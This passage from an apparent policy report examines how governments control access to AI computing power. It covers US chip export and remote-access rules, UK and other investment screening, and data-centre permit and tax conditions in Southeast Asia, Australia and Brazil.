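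That last provision is legally the weakest part of the rule. Operators who rented chips to Chinese companies before November could point to the Bureau's opinions of 2009 and 2014. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in its client note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), describes the rule's assertions about these earlier rentals as contestable. The Bureau's best answer is that a change of use has long counted as a transfer, but this doesn't cover an operator who kept the same tenant and the same use. Winning this argument might not help the operator much, because the threatened penalty is the loss of future chips, and the Export Control Reform Act exempts the Bureau's decisions from the usual statutory review by courts.

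### How many chips is 12 million TPP?

The H100's TPP is 15,832, so the sum for this older chip is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

It takes 758 H100s to exceed the threshold. For a newer chip, NVIDIA gives the B200 a speed of about 9,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers with sparsity, and half that without it:

4,500 × 8 = 36,000

12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 333.3

Either 758 H100s or 334 B200s are enough to reach the threshold. At eight chips per server, that is 95 H100 servers or 42 B200 servers. The H100s would draw at most about half a megawatt before cooling, while developers in Johor plan sites of tens or hundreds of megawatts. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero writes that the threshold covers almost any AI data center (Garcia Herrero, 2026, *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*), and these figures support that claim for sites whose main tenants are Chinese.

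The threshold is also low if the aim is to stop the largest models. At their theoretical peak on 16-bit numbers, 758 H100s would need more than four years to perform the 10²⁶ operations that triggered reporting under President Biden's 2023 order. They could perform 10²⁵, roughly the scale that Heim and colleagues attribute to GPT-4, in about five months. The threshold may be low because the Bureau wants to limit running advanced models as well as training them. Unless the Bureau raises it, each faster generation of chips will need fewer chips to reach it.

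An operator cannot avoid the limit by spreading a customer over several buildings. The rule counts "linked data centres" together, meaning facilities on a shared network that pool resources, balance work between them and replicate data as a single whole. Suppose a Chinese company rents 400 H100s in Johor and another 400 on the Indonesian island of Batam:

400 × 15,832 = 6,332,800 at each site

2 × 6,332,800 = 12,665,600

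Neither site exceeds 12 million alone, but together they do if they are linked. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the compute that serves covered companies from the rest. That would make the count easier to defend, but the operator would lose some of the efficiency it linked the sites to gain.

### The Entity List and the duty not to help

In November the Bureau placed Megaspeed and its affiliates on the Entity List, which restricts exports by company name rather than by country or quantity. No one, American or foreign, may supply a listed company with goods under US export law without a licence from the Bureau. The Bureau has used the list against suspected middlemen before. *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, records that the Bureau added 140 entities in December 2024, including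 firms in Singapore, Japan and South Korea.

A listing does not by itself forbid a landlord from renting floor space to the company. Landlords are at risk from a broader provision, General Prohibition Ten, which makes it an offence to store, use, service, finance or otherwise deal with goods while knowing that someone has exported or transferred them in violation of the rules, or is about to. This could cover a data centre that knowingly houses smuggled servers, or a bank that knowingly pays for them. American prosecutors may struggle to bring a Malaysian landlord to court, but the Bureau can also put the landlord on the Entity List, which may be worse than a fine for a business that depends on NVIDIA chips.

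### What lenders have done so far

Banks reacted to the new US chip curbs within weeks. Zankore, an Indonesian company that will rent out NVIDIA chips, signed a loan facility of up to US$3.1 billion in September 2026. Citigroup, ING, Natixis and United Overseas Bank have since asked whether Zankore can legally receive the chips and use them in Indonesia, including for remote customers, according to unnamed people quoted in AsiaOne's *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny* (2026). Efforts to share the loan among more lenders have stalled, and Zankore has drawn none of the money. NVIDIA's role as one of the partners developing Zankore did not reassure the banks.

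Lenders have also questioned a project outside the five countries. PaleBlueDot, a Californian firm, is seeking about US$600 million for a site in South Korea that would serve the Chinese social media platform Xiaohongshu. Only the data-centre licence could apply here, and whether it does may depend on whether the platform would use the chips to recommend posts or to train general models.

These reports of particular deals rest on a handful of anonymous sources, and it is less clear how far the practice has spread. The News International's *US chip curbs trigger bank scrutiny of Asia AI data centres* (2026) describes lenders as increasingly requiring proof of a US licence before they release money for chips. In AsiaOne's fuller account, Manoj Purush, a Singapore lawyer, said more cautiously that lenders may require this. Two people told the same reporters that banks might cancel undrawn loans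 if a borrower failed to get a licence, though this was a prediction and not a report of actual cancellations.

The available totals don't show whether the rule has affected borrowing. Borrowers in the Asia-Pacific region raised US$36.9 billion for data centres between January and 2 December 2026, 45 per cent more than in 2025, but the rule was in force for only the last two weeks of that period. It is also hard to tell whether the rule or the Megaspeed affair stalled the Malaysian deals that bankers described to Teoh, because both came in the same month.

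There are only estimates of how much computing power is at stake. Garcia Herrero estimates that 32 per cent of working data-centre capacity across Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia has Chinese owners or tenants, with the share above 45 per cent in Malaysia and Thailand. Her upper bound for the four countries is 63 per cent, which assumes that every unidentified tenant is Chinese. The range is wide because nobody publishes the customer lists, and the host governments may not have them.

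The gain for American cloud firms is also only a prediction. *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026), published by The Nation Thailand, cites an unnamed source in the Thai technology industry who said that Amazon, Microsoft and Google would face the least disruption, while Thai operators would spend more on licences and customer checks and might see projects delayed. The reasoning is sound, because a Thai firm and an American one can now order the same chips for the same building and only the Thai firm's supplier needs a licence. But there is no evidence yet that customers are moving to American firms. Such a shift would also run against Thailand's aim of building up a domestic industry, for which it has offered tax breaks.

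### Promises to Washington

The rule is unilateral, but the United States has also asked host states to accept its controls by treaty. Malaysia signed an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade with the United States on 26 October 2025, and Cambodia signed a similar one the same day. In exchange for limits on US tariffs, Malaysia agreed to cooperate in aligning with US export controls, including unilateral ones. It also agreed to keep Malaysian companies from undermining those controls by supplying what US companies may not. The agreement also provides for cooperation on investment security, including work towards a mechanism for reviewing foreign investment.

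If the agreement were in force, Malaysian ministers could no longer describe American controls as another country's business, as Singapore's ministers have done. But the agreement would not give Malaysian officials any new power over data centres. Malaysian courts do not apply a treaty as domestic law until parliament has legislated for it, so the government would still have to carry out its promises through the Strategic Trade Act, customs orders or a new statute.

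The agreement enters into force only after both governments complete their domestic procedures and notify each other. They had not done so by early 2026, and the agreement's status since then is uncertain. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court struck down the tariffs that President Trump had imposed under an emergency-powers statute. This removed part of what Malaysia stood to gain from the deal, although the president can impose tariffs under other laws. Because the agreement may not be in force, its terms are better evidence of US aims than of Malaysia's current obligations.

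### Enforcers or bargainers?

Arguably, a host state can do little except enforce American decisions. Malaysia's record supports this view. The government copied the American TPP thresholds into its Directive in July 2025, but sixteen months later the Bureau put Malaysia on a list of countries with a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion." The trade minister still told operators to comply with the new rule. Refusal would be risky, since the Bureau has said it will consider import restrictions, further licence requirements and a lower status in the US export-control system for countries that tolerate evasion. A host state could pass a law forbidding its companies to obey foreign controls, but it could not force NVIDIA to deliver the chips.

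The opposing view is that host governments have something the United States wants, because they control the buildings that house the chips. Without Malaysia's consent, American officials cannot enter a data centre in Johor, count its servers or seize a tenant's records. Southeast Asia may also supply a large share of China's computing power. Garcia Herrero cites an IFP estimate that China rents 23 per cent of its computing power abroad, and data that place two-thirds of its overseas rental demand in Southeast Asia. If both figures are right, the region supplies about 15 per cent of the computing power available to China.

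Some governments have bargained successfully. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed two state-linked companies, one in the United Arab Emirates and one in Saudi Arabia, to buy up to 35,000 each of NVIDIA's most advanced chips, or their equivalent, on security and reporting conditions. But the Gulf states could offer enormous investments in the United States, which Malaysia cannot match. Poorer countries have a more useful precedent in the US government's retreat from the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era plan for worldwide chip licensing that it never enforced. The retreat followed protests from partners, allies and industry, which suggests that host states do better when they object together. Host states can comment on the present rule until 19 January 2027.

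Host states' prospects also depend on negotiations between Washington and Beijing, in which they take no part. China's commerce ministry has threatened countermeasures, as EconoTimes reported in *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026), and the trade truce between the two countries expires on 10 January. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, a research note of 2 December, Rhodium Group describes two options for Washington, making deals with China or enforcing controls firmly, and expects something in between. A host state that expels its Chinese tenants in December could find in February that the United States has since licensed them.

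The first view describes the position on chips more accurately. A host state without chipmakers cannot authorise what Washington forbids, and it can bargain mostly over the terms of its cooperation. It can still be stricter than the United States, for example towards an American cloud provider that needs no licence, or a Chinese tenant with only 300 H100s. To satisfy their suppliers and lenders, operators must now find out who owns their customers and who ultimately uses the machines. This information, which Malaysia's trade law never gave its government, could also help the host state, but at present it goes to exporters, banks and the Bureau. The host government will see it only if it uses some power of its own to request a copy.

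## Investment screening

Investment screening gives a host government a chance to ask for that customer information when someone buys into a data centre. Officials review purchases and similar deals, usually for risks to national security, and can refuse them or attach conditions. Malaysia had no general screening system when it agreed with Washington in October 2025 to work towards one. The United Kingdom is a good case for testing what screening can do about compute, because it has had a system since January 2022 and its government must publish a notice whenever it makes a final order against a deal.

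### Notification, call-in and final orders

The main test in the UK's *National Security and Investment Act 2021* is whether an investor gains control of a firm. This happens when the investor's holding of shares or votes rises above 25 or 50 per cent, or reaches 75 per cent. An investor also gains control if its votes let it pass or block any class of company resolution, or if it is able "materially to influence" the firm's policy. The law firm Travers Smith notes that a stake of 10 to 15 per cent sometimes gives material influence, even without a seat on the board.

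In 17 sensitive sectors, a buyer who will cross one of the thresholds for shares or votes must notify the government and wait for approval. Without approval the deal is void, and the buyer risks up to five years in prison or a fine of £10 million or 5 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Officials have 30 working days to clear a notified deal or call it in for a full assessment. The call-in power is wider than the duty to notify, because ministers can use it in any sector and when someone gains control of an asset or only material influence over a company. They must reasonably suspect a risk to national security, and must act within six months of learning of the deal and normally within five years of the deal itself. During the assessment officials can demand documents and summon witnesses, and the time they spend waiting for answers does not count towards the statutory deadline.

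Ministers then either clear the deal or make a final order. The order can impose conditions, block the deal or unwind one that has already closed, but it must be necessary and proportionate to the risk.

| Deal | Can ministers call it in? | Must the buyer notify? |
|---|---|---|
| Buying an existing firm | Yes, above 25 per cent, or below that with material influence | Yes in the 17 sectors, except for material influence alone |
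| Buying chips or land | Yes, if the buyer can then use the asset or direct its use | No |
| Building a new site | Not the building work itself, but possibly the purchase of the land or chips | No |
| Signing a customer contract | Only if it gives influence over the firm or rights over an asset | No |

The UK's *National Security and Investment Act 2021* defines assets to include "tangible moveable property", which clearly covers GPUs, so ministers could in principle call in a purchase of 10,000 AI chips. They would first have to learn of the purchase, however, and the government's statement on its use of the power gives buyers little reason to report one. Ministers expect to call in an asset mainly when someone could use it in one of the 17 sectors or a closely linked activity, or when it is land near a sensitive site, and only rarely in other cases.

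### Which data centres are covered

Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026) lists the 17 sectors, which include artificial intelligence, computing hardware and data infrastructure. Their definitions date from 2021 and fit today's compute industry badly. The AI sector covers firms that develop AI for identifying or tracking people, objects and events, for advanced robotics or for cyber security. The computing hardware sector covers designing and making processors, so a firm that merely owns GPUs is outside it. The data infrastructure sector mostly covers firms that handle data for listed public authorities, or sites where telecoms networks connect. A commercial data centre full of H100s can therefore fall outside all three if it has only private customers.

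The UK government proposed changes in July 2025 and settled them in March 2026 in the *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations* (2026). The definition of data infrastructure will cover every data centre that a third party operates and certain cloud providers. Some respondents wanted to exempt data centres too minor to affect national security. The government refused because a small site can be vital to someone, and because a single buyer could buy many sites that each fell below an exemption threshold.

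The AI sector will narrow to firms that create or modify AI systems, excluding most that only use them. Some respondents suggested defining it partly by computing power, but the government did not include this among its revisions. Computing hardware will move into a new semiconductors sector. These changes shift attention from firms that use AI to firms that house computing hardware. The changes need secondary legislation, which the government still only "intends to lay", according to the Cabinet Office's *Investment screening powers protect national security and support growth* (2026), published in July. The 2021 definitions therefore still applied then.

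### The figures for 2025–26

The government received 1,324 notifications in the year to March 2026, up from 1,143 the year before. It called in 60 deals and made nine final orders, of which eight imposed conditions and one blocked the deal. Clifford Chance's *NSIA Annual Report 2025-26* (2026), a law firm's summary of the official report, gives the detail:

- Parties had notified 54 of the 60 deals. Officials found the other six themselves.
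- Three of the nine final orders concerned data infrastructure.
- UK-linked buyers featured in five of the nine orders and Chinese-linked buyers in three. A deal can have buyers of several origins, and the Act applies to British buyers as well as foreign ones.
- When a deal ended in a final order, the median time from notification was 122 working days, or about six months.
- Officials identified 42 possible cases of buyers completing a deal without the approval they needed, and fined nobody.

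Judging by these numbers, the system seems to gather far more information than it uses to intervene. That may be useful to a government that wants to know who owns its data centres, but the information comes from buyers and covers only one point in time. An ordinary clearance does not require the operator to report its customers a year later.

### What the orders require

The three orders that concerned data infrastructure are hard to identify because the published notices give the parties, the conditions and the risk but not the sector. The UK government's *Notices of final orders under the National Security and Investment Act 2021* (2022), a running log last updated in April 2026, lists no order with a well-known data-centre operator in its title. The order most clearly about computing concerns quantum computers, experimental machines that calculate with the quantum states of particles.

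In September 2025 ministers let the American company IonQ buy Oxford Ionics, a British developer of quantum computers. Under the UK government's *Acquisition of Oxford Ionics Limited by IonQ Inc* (2025), the companies must host current and future generations of Oxford Ionics' hardware in the UK, so that it is available for independent assessment as part of government programmes. They must also keep the scientists, engineers and manufacturing capacity for this hardware in the country. The order leaves IonQ free to choose who uses the machines. Ministers could set similar terms for AI chips if a deal put a national capability at risk, for instance by requiring a buyer to keep a stated amount of total processing performance (TPP) in the UK.

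The sale of a British chip company shows how slow unwinding a deal can be. Future Technology Devices International (FTDI) is best known for chips that connect devices by USB. In December 2021, a holding company ultimately owned by Chinese state-backed funds bought 80.2 per cent of it, according to DWF's *High Court clarifies timing rules under the NSI Act 2021* (2025). The Act was not yet in force, but it applies to deals made from 12 November 2020.

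Nobody notified the UK government of the purchase of a stake in Future Technology Devices International Limited (FTDI). According to Clifford Chance's *UK High Court upholds NSIA order to divest on national security grounds* (2025), officials learned who the real owner was on 23 May 2023, while looking into a different Chinese company. Ministers called the deal in for review on 22 November, just before their six-month deadline, and ordered the owner to sell a year later. The High Court upheld the order in July 2025. The buyer of the stake, Willow Vision, also needed approval, which it received under the UK government's *Acquisition of an 80.2% shareholding in Future Technology Devices International Limited* (2026), subject to conditions on payments, communications and FTDI's later activities.

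About four and a half years passed between the original purchase and that approval, longer than AI chips usually stay in use for training leading models. An order this slow would return a data centre after its best machines had already been used for their most important work.

### Australia, Canada, India and Singapore

Other screening laws have different triggers for review, and the choice of trigger largely determines whether a law can cover a data centre that a foreign firm builds from scratch.

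| Country | Main trigger | Newly built data centre? |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | A foreign person takes a direct interest, usually 10 per cent, in a "national security business", or starts one | Yes, if it qualifies as such a business; ministers can call in some others |
| Canada | A foreign investor buys all or part of an entity operating in Canada, or establishes one | Yes |
| India (2020 rule) | Investment from a country with a land border with India, or with a beneficial owner there | Yes, for these investors only |
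| Singapore | Anyone reaches certain stakes in an entity the government has designated | Only after designation |

Australia's system is the most detailed. A data centre can count as a national security business if it stores or processes important data for the government or for operators of other critical infrastructure. A foreign investor needs approval to start such a business, whatever its value. Foreign investors also usually need approval to buy vacant commercial land, and those linked to a state generally need it to start any business. The government can call in other deals for review up to ten years afterwards.

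Canada can review minority investments by foreign investors and new businesses that they set up. It used the second power in November 2024, when it ordered the winding-up of TikTok Technology Canada, a business established by the Chinese company ByteDance. A judge set the order aside in January 2026 and sent the matter back to the minister. The power does not cover every new data centre, because a cloud provider that already operates in Canada can add another building without establishing a new entity.

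India introduced Press Note 3 in April 2020, when the government feared that foreign buyers would acquire Indian companies cheaply during the pandemic. The rule requires government approval for investors from neighbouring countries, above all China, in every sector. It originally applied to stakes of any size, but in March 2026 the government relaxed it for investors in which people from those countries hold no more than 10 per cent and have no control. The rule covers investment in new Indian subsidiaries as well as existing ones, so it can stop a Chinese company from building a data centre. An American company needs no approval under the rule to build one, even if it plans to rent every chip to a Chinese customer. India screens investment by the owner's nationality, whereas the American chip rule of November 2026 also takes the customer's nationality into account.

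Singapore's Significant Investments Review Act 2024 covers a list of designated entities. Any investor, Singaporean or foreign, must notify the government after reaching 5 per cent of a designated entity and get approval before reaching 12, 25 or 50 per cent. None of the first nine entities on the list was mainly a data-centre operator. The minister can add one on national security grounds, but building a data centre does not itself trigger any requirement under the Act. Singapore has since turned instead to licensing, through a law of October 2026 that covers data centres with an IT load of at least 3 megawatts, as CNA's *MPs back tighter data centre regulations but raise questions on competitiveness, sustainability* (2026) reports.

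### A foreign fund buys 30 per cent

Suppose a foreign fund wants to buy 30 per cent of a local operator that owns 2,000 H100s. In Britain, the purchase would cross the 25 per cent threshold, so ministers could call it in for review. Whether the fund must notify the government currently depends on the operator's customers, because a contract with a listed public authority can bring the operator within the definition of data infrastructure. Under the planned definition, the fund would have to notify regardless of who the operator's customers are, provided the operator runs the site for others.

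Australia would require approval if the operator were a national security business, and Canada could review the stake. India's 2020 rule would apply only to a fund with the relevant links to a neighbouring country, and Singapore's rule would cover only operators on its list.

Screening works best for this deal. Officials can demand the customer list while the fund is waiting for a decision, and the fund has good reason to supply what it can. They should settle the conditions then, because a later increase in the fund's stake from 30 to 49 per cent would cross no further share threshold under the British Act, and ministers might not get another chance to impose them.

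### A foreign firm builds its own site

If the foreign firm forms a new subsidiary, buys land and fills a new building with its own chips, Canada can review the establishment of the business. Australia and India can intervene in the cases described above, while Singapore would have to designate the company or rely on its licensing law.

British ministers can review an investment only if it involves an asset or firm that already exists. Their statement on the call-in power allows them to review a newly incorporated company if its creation transfers control over an existing asset or firm. For a new data centre, the land is an existing asset, and the chips are assets too. The land would interest ministers mainly if it were near a sensitive site, though they may also consider what the buyer intends to do with it.

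In 2024 UK ministers also used the grant of a licence as grounds to review a planned 80-megawatt battery in Immingham, on England's east coast. The government's order, *Acquisition of control over an 80 megawatt battery energy storage system* (2024), treats the grant of the electricity generation licence as the moment when the company gained control of the battery. A data centre does not ordinarily need such a licence, although one with its own large power station might. The order at least shows that ministers will read "control" broadly when new infrastructure worries them.

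### A foreign lab rents most of the chips

In the last deal, the operator stays in local hands and a foreign AI lab rents 1,600 of its 2,000 H100s for five years. The lab decides what four-fifths of the machines do, which gives it more practical control over the compute than the 30 per cent shareholder would have. But the lab has bought no shares and set up no company, so the Canadian, Indian and Singaporean triggers do not apply. Australian law covers some agreements to use a business's assets, but generally only those that shift control of the business. It also treats a right to occupy land as an interest in land if the term is likely to exceed five years. That might cover a tenant who rents a whole hall for six years, but is unlikely to cover a customer who logs in from abroad.

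One possible argument for a review in Britain is that such a large customer can materially influence the operator's policy. Ministers made such a finding in January 2024 about a "strategic relationship agreement" between Vodafone and the Emirati telecoms group e&. *The rights and interests conferred to Emirates Telecommunications Group Company PJSC* (UK government, 2024) regulates Vodafone's board and requires notice of changes to the agreement. But e& also held 14.6 per cent of Vodafone, as Travers Smith points out, and the agreement gave it a seat on the board. The argument is much weaker for a lab that is only a customer and has no say over the operator's prices, expansion or directors.

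The other argument seems stronger, although no published order applies it to rented compute. Under section 9 of the Act, a person gains control of an asset by acquiring a right "in, or in relation to" it that enables the person "to use the asset". Those words fit quite naturally if the contract reserves 1,600 identified GPUs for the lab alone, but less well if the operator promises only a quantity of computing time and may supply it from any machine. A court might also hesitate to treat every hour of cloud rental as a potential trigger event. The best reply is that the Act already covers ordinary purchases of land and equipment, and that the government can use the power only if it suspects a risk to national security.

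Even on that reading, the rental would probably go unscreened, because the lab has no duty to notify officials and they might never hear of the contract. The planned changes to the sectors would not help, since they concern buying firms.

The Act does contain a way to close this gap. Section 6 lets ministers make regulations extending mandatory notification to assets of a specified description. They could name AI chips and set a threshold, such as control of more than 12 million TPP for over a year. The lab's 1,600 chips would be well above it:

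1,600 × 15,832 = 25,331,200

Such a regulation would need no new statute, but it would depend on the untested reading of section 9. It would also add to the workload of officials, who already take an average of 11 working days just to accept a mandatory notification, up from seven the year before.

### Conditions from an earlier deal

If the fund's purchase came first, ministers could use it to prepare for the lab. The Immingham order is the closest precedent. It requires the battery's owner to get approval before changing its power offtaker, the company that takes the site's electricity to use or sell. The order also restricts what information the offtaker may share, and it names as a party "any Power Offtaker appointed" to the site, so it bound companies that nobody had yet chosen. Like the lab, an offtaker can have a large say in how equipment runs without owning it.

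Other orders impose milder conditions. The UK government's *Acquisitions of interest in RETN Limited by Laviks Limited and Astern GmbH* (2025) requires RETN, a telecoms network company, to tell officials about possible contracts with public authorities. The UK government's *Acquisition of Manx Telecom Trading Limited by Dunlop Bidco Limited* (2026) requires Manx Telecom to keep providing certain services to the government for as long as it has a contract to do so. Ministers could combine these models for a data centre by requiring the operator to report every large customer, seek approval for any that wanted more than a set amount of TPP, and honour its existing contracts with public bodies.

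The main legal difficulty is that the condition has to address a risk from the deal under review. Ministers can easily show such a risk if the fund has ties to the lab, or to a government that might want the chips. If it is a Canadian pension fund with no such ties, a ban on Chinese tenants looks like general policy that ministers are using the deal to impose. A duty to report large customers would be easier to defend, particularly if the fund were financing the extra chips.

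Even where the connection is sound, these conditions have practical limits. Approval works much better for a site with one or two dominant customers than for a cloud provider with thousands. The lab could also split its order among affiliates unless the condition counted them together. If an operator's ownership has not changed, ministers have no screening order to attach conditions to, though the operator may still need planning permission, a grid connection or a tax break.

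## Permits, power connections and tax breaks

A foreign firm that builds its own site can often avoid investment screening, but it still needs land, a grid connection and usually a water supply. It will probably also want tax relief on the chips, which account for much of the cost of an AI data centre. Public bodies or regulated utilities control most of these, and the firm needs them before it can earn anything.

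Officials can attach conditions to each approval. Building conditions set requirements for the site, such as how efficiently it must use electricity. Officials can also set access conditions, which determine who may use the chips or how much computing capacity the operator must keep for local users.

| What the developer needs | Who usually decides | Typical building condition | Scope for an access condition |
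|---|---|---|---|
| Land and planning permission | A planning authority, or the state as landlord | Noise limits, energy efficiency | Small under planning law, larger in a state lease |
| Grid connection | A utility and its regulator | Renewable supply, payment for new lines | Some, if officials ration scarce power |
| Water | A water company or local government | Recycled water, a daily limit | Very small |
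| Tax relief | A finance ministry or investment agency | Efficiency, local purchasing | Large, including a reserved share of capacity |

The last column differs because each official may consider different things. A planning officer normally has to show that a condition concerns the use of land, so a condition on customers' nationality is hard to justify when nationality has no effect on noise or traffic. A government that leases out its own land or gives up its own revenue can ask for much more, but few have used that freedom to set terms on access to computing power.

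### Singapore's pause and two competitions

Singapore could stop most new data centres in 2019 without passing a law because the state owns most of the land. According to MTI's *Written reply to PQ on new data centres* (2021), the trade ministry's answer to parliament, the government had approved 14 data centres on industrial state land in five years, with 768 megawatts (MW) of capacity for computers, up from 12 with 307 MW in the previous five years. It then paused the release of state land for data centres and their development on existing state land.

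The ministry had finished its review by January 2022, when Singapore had more than 70 data centres with a total capacity of about 1,000 MW. It said it would be "more selective" (MTI, *Written reply to PQ on data centres*, 2022). Since then, firms have mainly had to compete for a fixed amount of new capacity. The Economic Development Board (EDB), which promotes investment, runs the competitions with the country's media and communications regulator.

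| | Pilot round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | 2022 | December 2025 |
| Provisional awards | July 2023 | August 2026 |
| Capacity | About 80 MW | 200 MW |
| Proposals | More than 20 | More than 20 |
| Winners | AirTrunk with ByteDance, Equinix, GDS, Microsoft | Digital Realty, Equinix, Keppel Data Centres, ST Telemedia Global Data Centres |

The pilot results come from EDB's *Four data centre proposals selected as part of pilot Data Centre* (2023). EDB's *Launch of second data centre* (2025) set out strategic, economic and environmental criteria for the second round. Applicants had to explain how they would strengthen Singapore as a hub for technologies such as AI, and what they would add in research, training or business spending. They also had to power at least half of the new capacity from approved green sources, such as biomethane or low-carbon hydrogen, and achieve a power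 usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.25 or better. PUE is the site's total energy use divided by the energy its computers use, so a PUE of 1.25 allows one unit of energy for cooling and other overheads for every four the computers use.

Each of the four winners received 50 MW, and all will build on Jurong Island, an industrial site off the south-west coast. EDB's *Four data centre proposals selected as part of second data centre* (2026) lists "anchoring advanced compute capabilities in Singapore" among the strengths of their bids. That phrase refers to where the machines are, and the published criteria for the round do not reserve any capacity for Singaporean users.

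The 2026 winners also mainly rent space to other firms. In the pilot, officials knew more about who would use the capacity because they chose ByteDance and Microsoft, which run large computing services of their own. To learn as much about the second round, they would need the awards or leases to include terms covering tenants. Singapore's new licensing law for data centres could also provide this information if the licences require operators to report their customers.

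The next competition may be some way off. EDB will review the need for one in 18 to 24 months.

### Did construction move to Johor?

Johor lies across a narrow strait from Singapore, and its data centre boom followed the moratorium. Gulf Times' *Malaysia’s data centre boom faces scrutiny over power, water, community impact* (2026), an article by two Reuters reporters, calls the state the moratorium's "overwhelming, $35bn beneficiary". Amazon, Microsoft, Tencent and Alibaba invested there. Singapore's officials seem to have expected some division of labour, since EDB praised the pilot winners for linking their sites to data centres abroad.

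A rough calculation shows how much the pause could have displaced. If Singapore had continued to approve capacity at its earlier rate for the three years from 2019 to 2022, it would have added:

768 ÷ 5 × 3 ≈ 461 MW

Malaysia's data centres were drawing 603 MW in June 2025, according to EdgeProp's *Data centres consume only about half declared power capacity*. Even allowing for cooling, which only the Malaysian figure is likely to include, this is close enough to the capacity Singapore might have added during the pause that displaced projects could account for much of it. They cannot account for what Malaysia has approved since. Mustaffa gives a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 MW for the country's 117 data centres, many of them unbuilt, which is about fifty times the capacity Singapore might have added.

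Other causes explain the later growth better. Land and electricity cost less in Johor, and demand for AI computing rose steeply after the pause ended. From 2022, American export controls also gave Chinese companies a reason to rent chips outside China, and The Star's *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (2026) describes some Malaysian projects as dependent on that demand. These changes came within a few years of one another, so nobody can say exactly how much each contributed. The pause probably gave Johor its start as a data centre hub, but it is weak evidence that strict terms in one country will move a whole industry to a neighbouring country.

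### How Malaysia vets projects

Malaysia began to choose among projects only after the boom was under way. A federal Data Centre Task Force has vetted applications since February 2025, while state governments, which control most land, set their own terms. The trade ministry, MITI, promised in July 2026 to approve projects only where there is enough energy and water for residents and local industry, according to The Star's *Government to approve data centre projects only if energy, water supply are* (2026). In November, Saidina (2026) reported in *Pembangunan pusat data harus berupaya pastikan bekalan air cukup* that a company will not get permission if it cannot secure its own water supply without harming households.

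In the latest count, to 1 November 2026, the task force had approved 60 data centre projects in Peninsular Malaysia worth RM368.39 billion, according to a parliamentary answer by MITI reported in Astro Awani's *Projek pusat data di Semenanjung catat pelaburan diluluskan RM368.39 bilion*. Four were operating, 13 were under construction and 43 were still at the planning stage.

An earlier answer from the Digital Ministry, reported in The Star's *27 data centre projects worth RM225.97bil approved under task force* (2026), is hard to reconcile with this. 蕃新聞's *馬來西亞資料中心核准27案，只有1座開始營運* (2026), a Taiwanese report on the same answer, adds that one of the 27 was operating in July and the other 26 were under construction. The number under construction can't have fallen from 26 to 13 by November if only three more projects had opened, so the ministries must be using different definitions. The Star's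 *Data centre task force receives over 40 applications in 2026* (2026) shows that interest remained high, but neither answer, as reported, gives the number of refusals, so it is impossible to judge how strict the vetting is.

Most of the known conditions concern the building or its suppliers:

- Approved projects must meet a local content requirement of at least 30 per cent and report to MIDA, the investment agency, every six months.
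- Johor has banned two categories of data centre that need as much as 50 million litres of water a day, and new projects there must show where their electricity will come from.
- Selangor, the richest state, checks proposals against global efficiency standards and applies the 30 per cent rule to areas such as chip design and cooling systems.

Local content means buying from Malaysian suppliers. An operator could meet the requirement in full and rent every chip to customers abroad.

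Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament that the government had stopped new applications for data centres that have no AI or high-technology component and come mainly for cheap power and water, according to Malaysiakini's *Govt restricting non-AI data centres amid energy concerns, says PM*. Asked whether the planned AI bill would cover energy use, he suggested using existing energy laws instead. The policy favours AI, which is the opposite of what a government worried about AI would want, but it shows that officials can sort applicants by purpose without an AI law. They still have to rely largely on the applicant's description, and an operator can change what its machines do after the data centre opens.

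Electricity figures are also a weak guide to the amount of computing. In June 2025, Malaysian data centres drew 603 MW, 47 per cent of the maximum demand they had declared. A source who had managed a Malaysian project told Mustaffa that operators may book large amounts of power before they have customers, because the profit from a fixed energy price could exceed the penalty for not using the power. If officials ration connections, such bookings can keep out firms that would use the power now. They also put investment in the grid at risk because some operators make only short commitments, as Eco-Business' *Data centre boom creates investment risk for Malaysia’s power system* describes. A deadline after which unused capacity returns to the state would help with both problems.

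The six-monthly reports that operators file with MIDA may be Malaysia's most useful tool for governing access. MIDA already has a channel to operators, which it was to use for its notice about firms on the American blacklist. If it also asked operators to report their number of AI chips and the names of their largest customers, it would learn much of what the trade minister wants to learn through a new monitoring law. The requirement might not cover operators approved before 2025, and others could object that they never agreed to disclose their customers.

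### Australia's expectations

Australia is trying to influence developers without a binding rule. In March 2026, its federal government published expectations for data centres and AI infrastructure. *Regulating the data centre boom* (Boulougouris, Earl and colleagues, 2026), a law-firm analysis, summarises them as five benchmarks: developers should put the national interest first, support the energy transition, use water efficiently, invest in Australian skills, and strengthen research, innovation and local capability.

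These expectations indicate which proposals the government will favour when it assesses major projects, but they create no offence and change no statute. A developer that ignores them risks a slower or less favourable response. That threat is credible where power is short. In New South Wales, data centres are forecast to use 11 per cent of grid electricity by 2030, up from 5 per cent in 2026, and the state is considering how to make them pay for the infrastructure they need.

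A term on compute access, such as cheap chip time for universities, fits naturally under the benchmark on research and local capability. Boulougouris and colleagues do not specify how much compute a developer must offer. Without a figure, a company could plausibly claim to meet the benchmark with a scholarship programme.

The Australian government applies the expectations through memorandums of understanding. It signed the first on 1 April 2026 with Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. Anthropic rents chips on a huge scale, so the government is dealing directly with the kind of customer that permits and share purchases usually miss. But such memorandums are seldom enforceable in court, and a company with something to hide has little reason to sign one.

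### Brazil's reserved share

Brazil has gone further and tied a tax break to a share of the computing itself. The government created Redata, a special tax regime for data centres, in September 2025 by a provisional measure, which is a presidential decree that has the force of law but lapses unless Congress adopts it in time. A summary from the Senado Federal, Brazil's Senate, lists what companies had to provide in return for the relief:

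- 10 per cent of capacity for the domestic market
- 2 per cent for research and development
- renewable energy
- proven efficiency in the use of water

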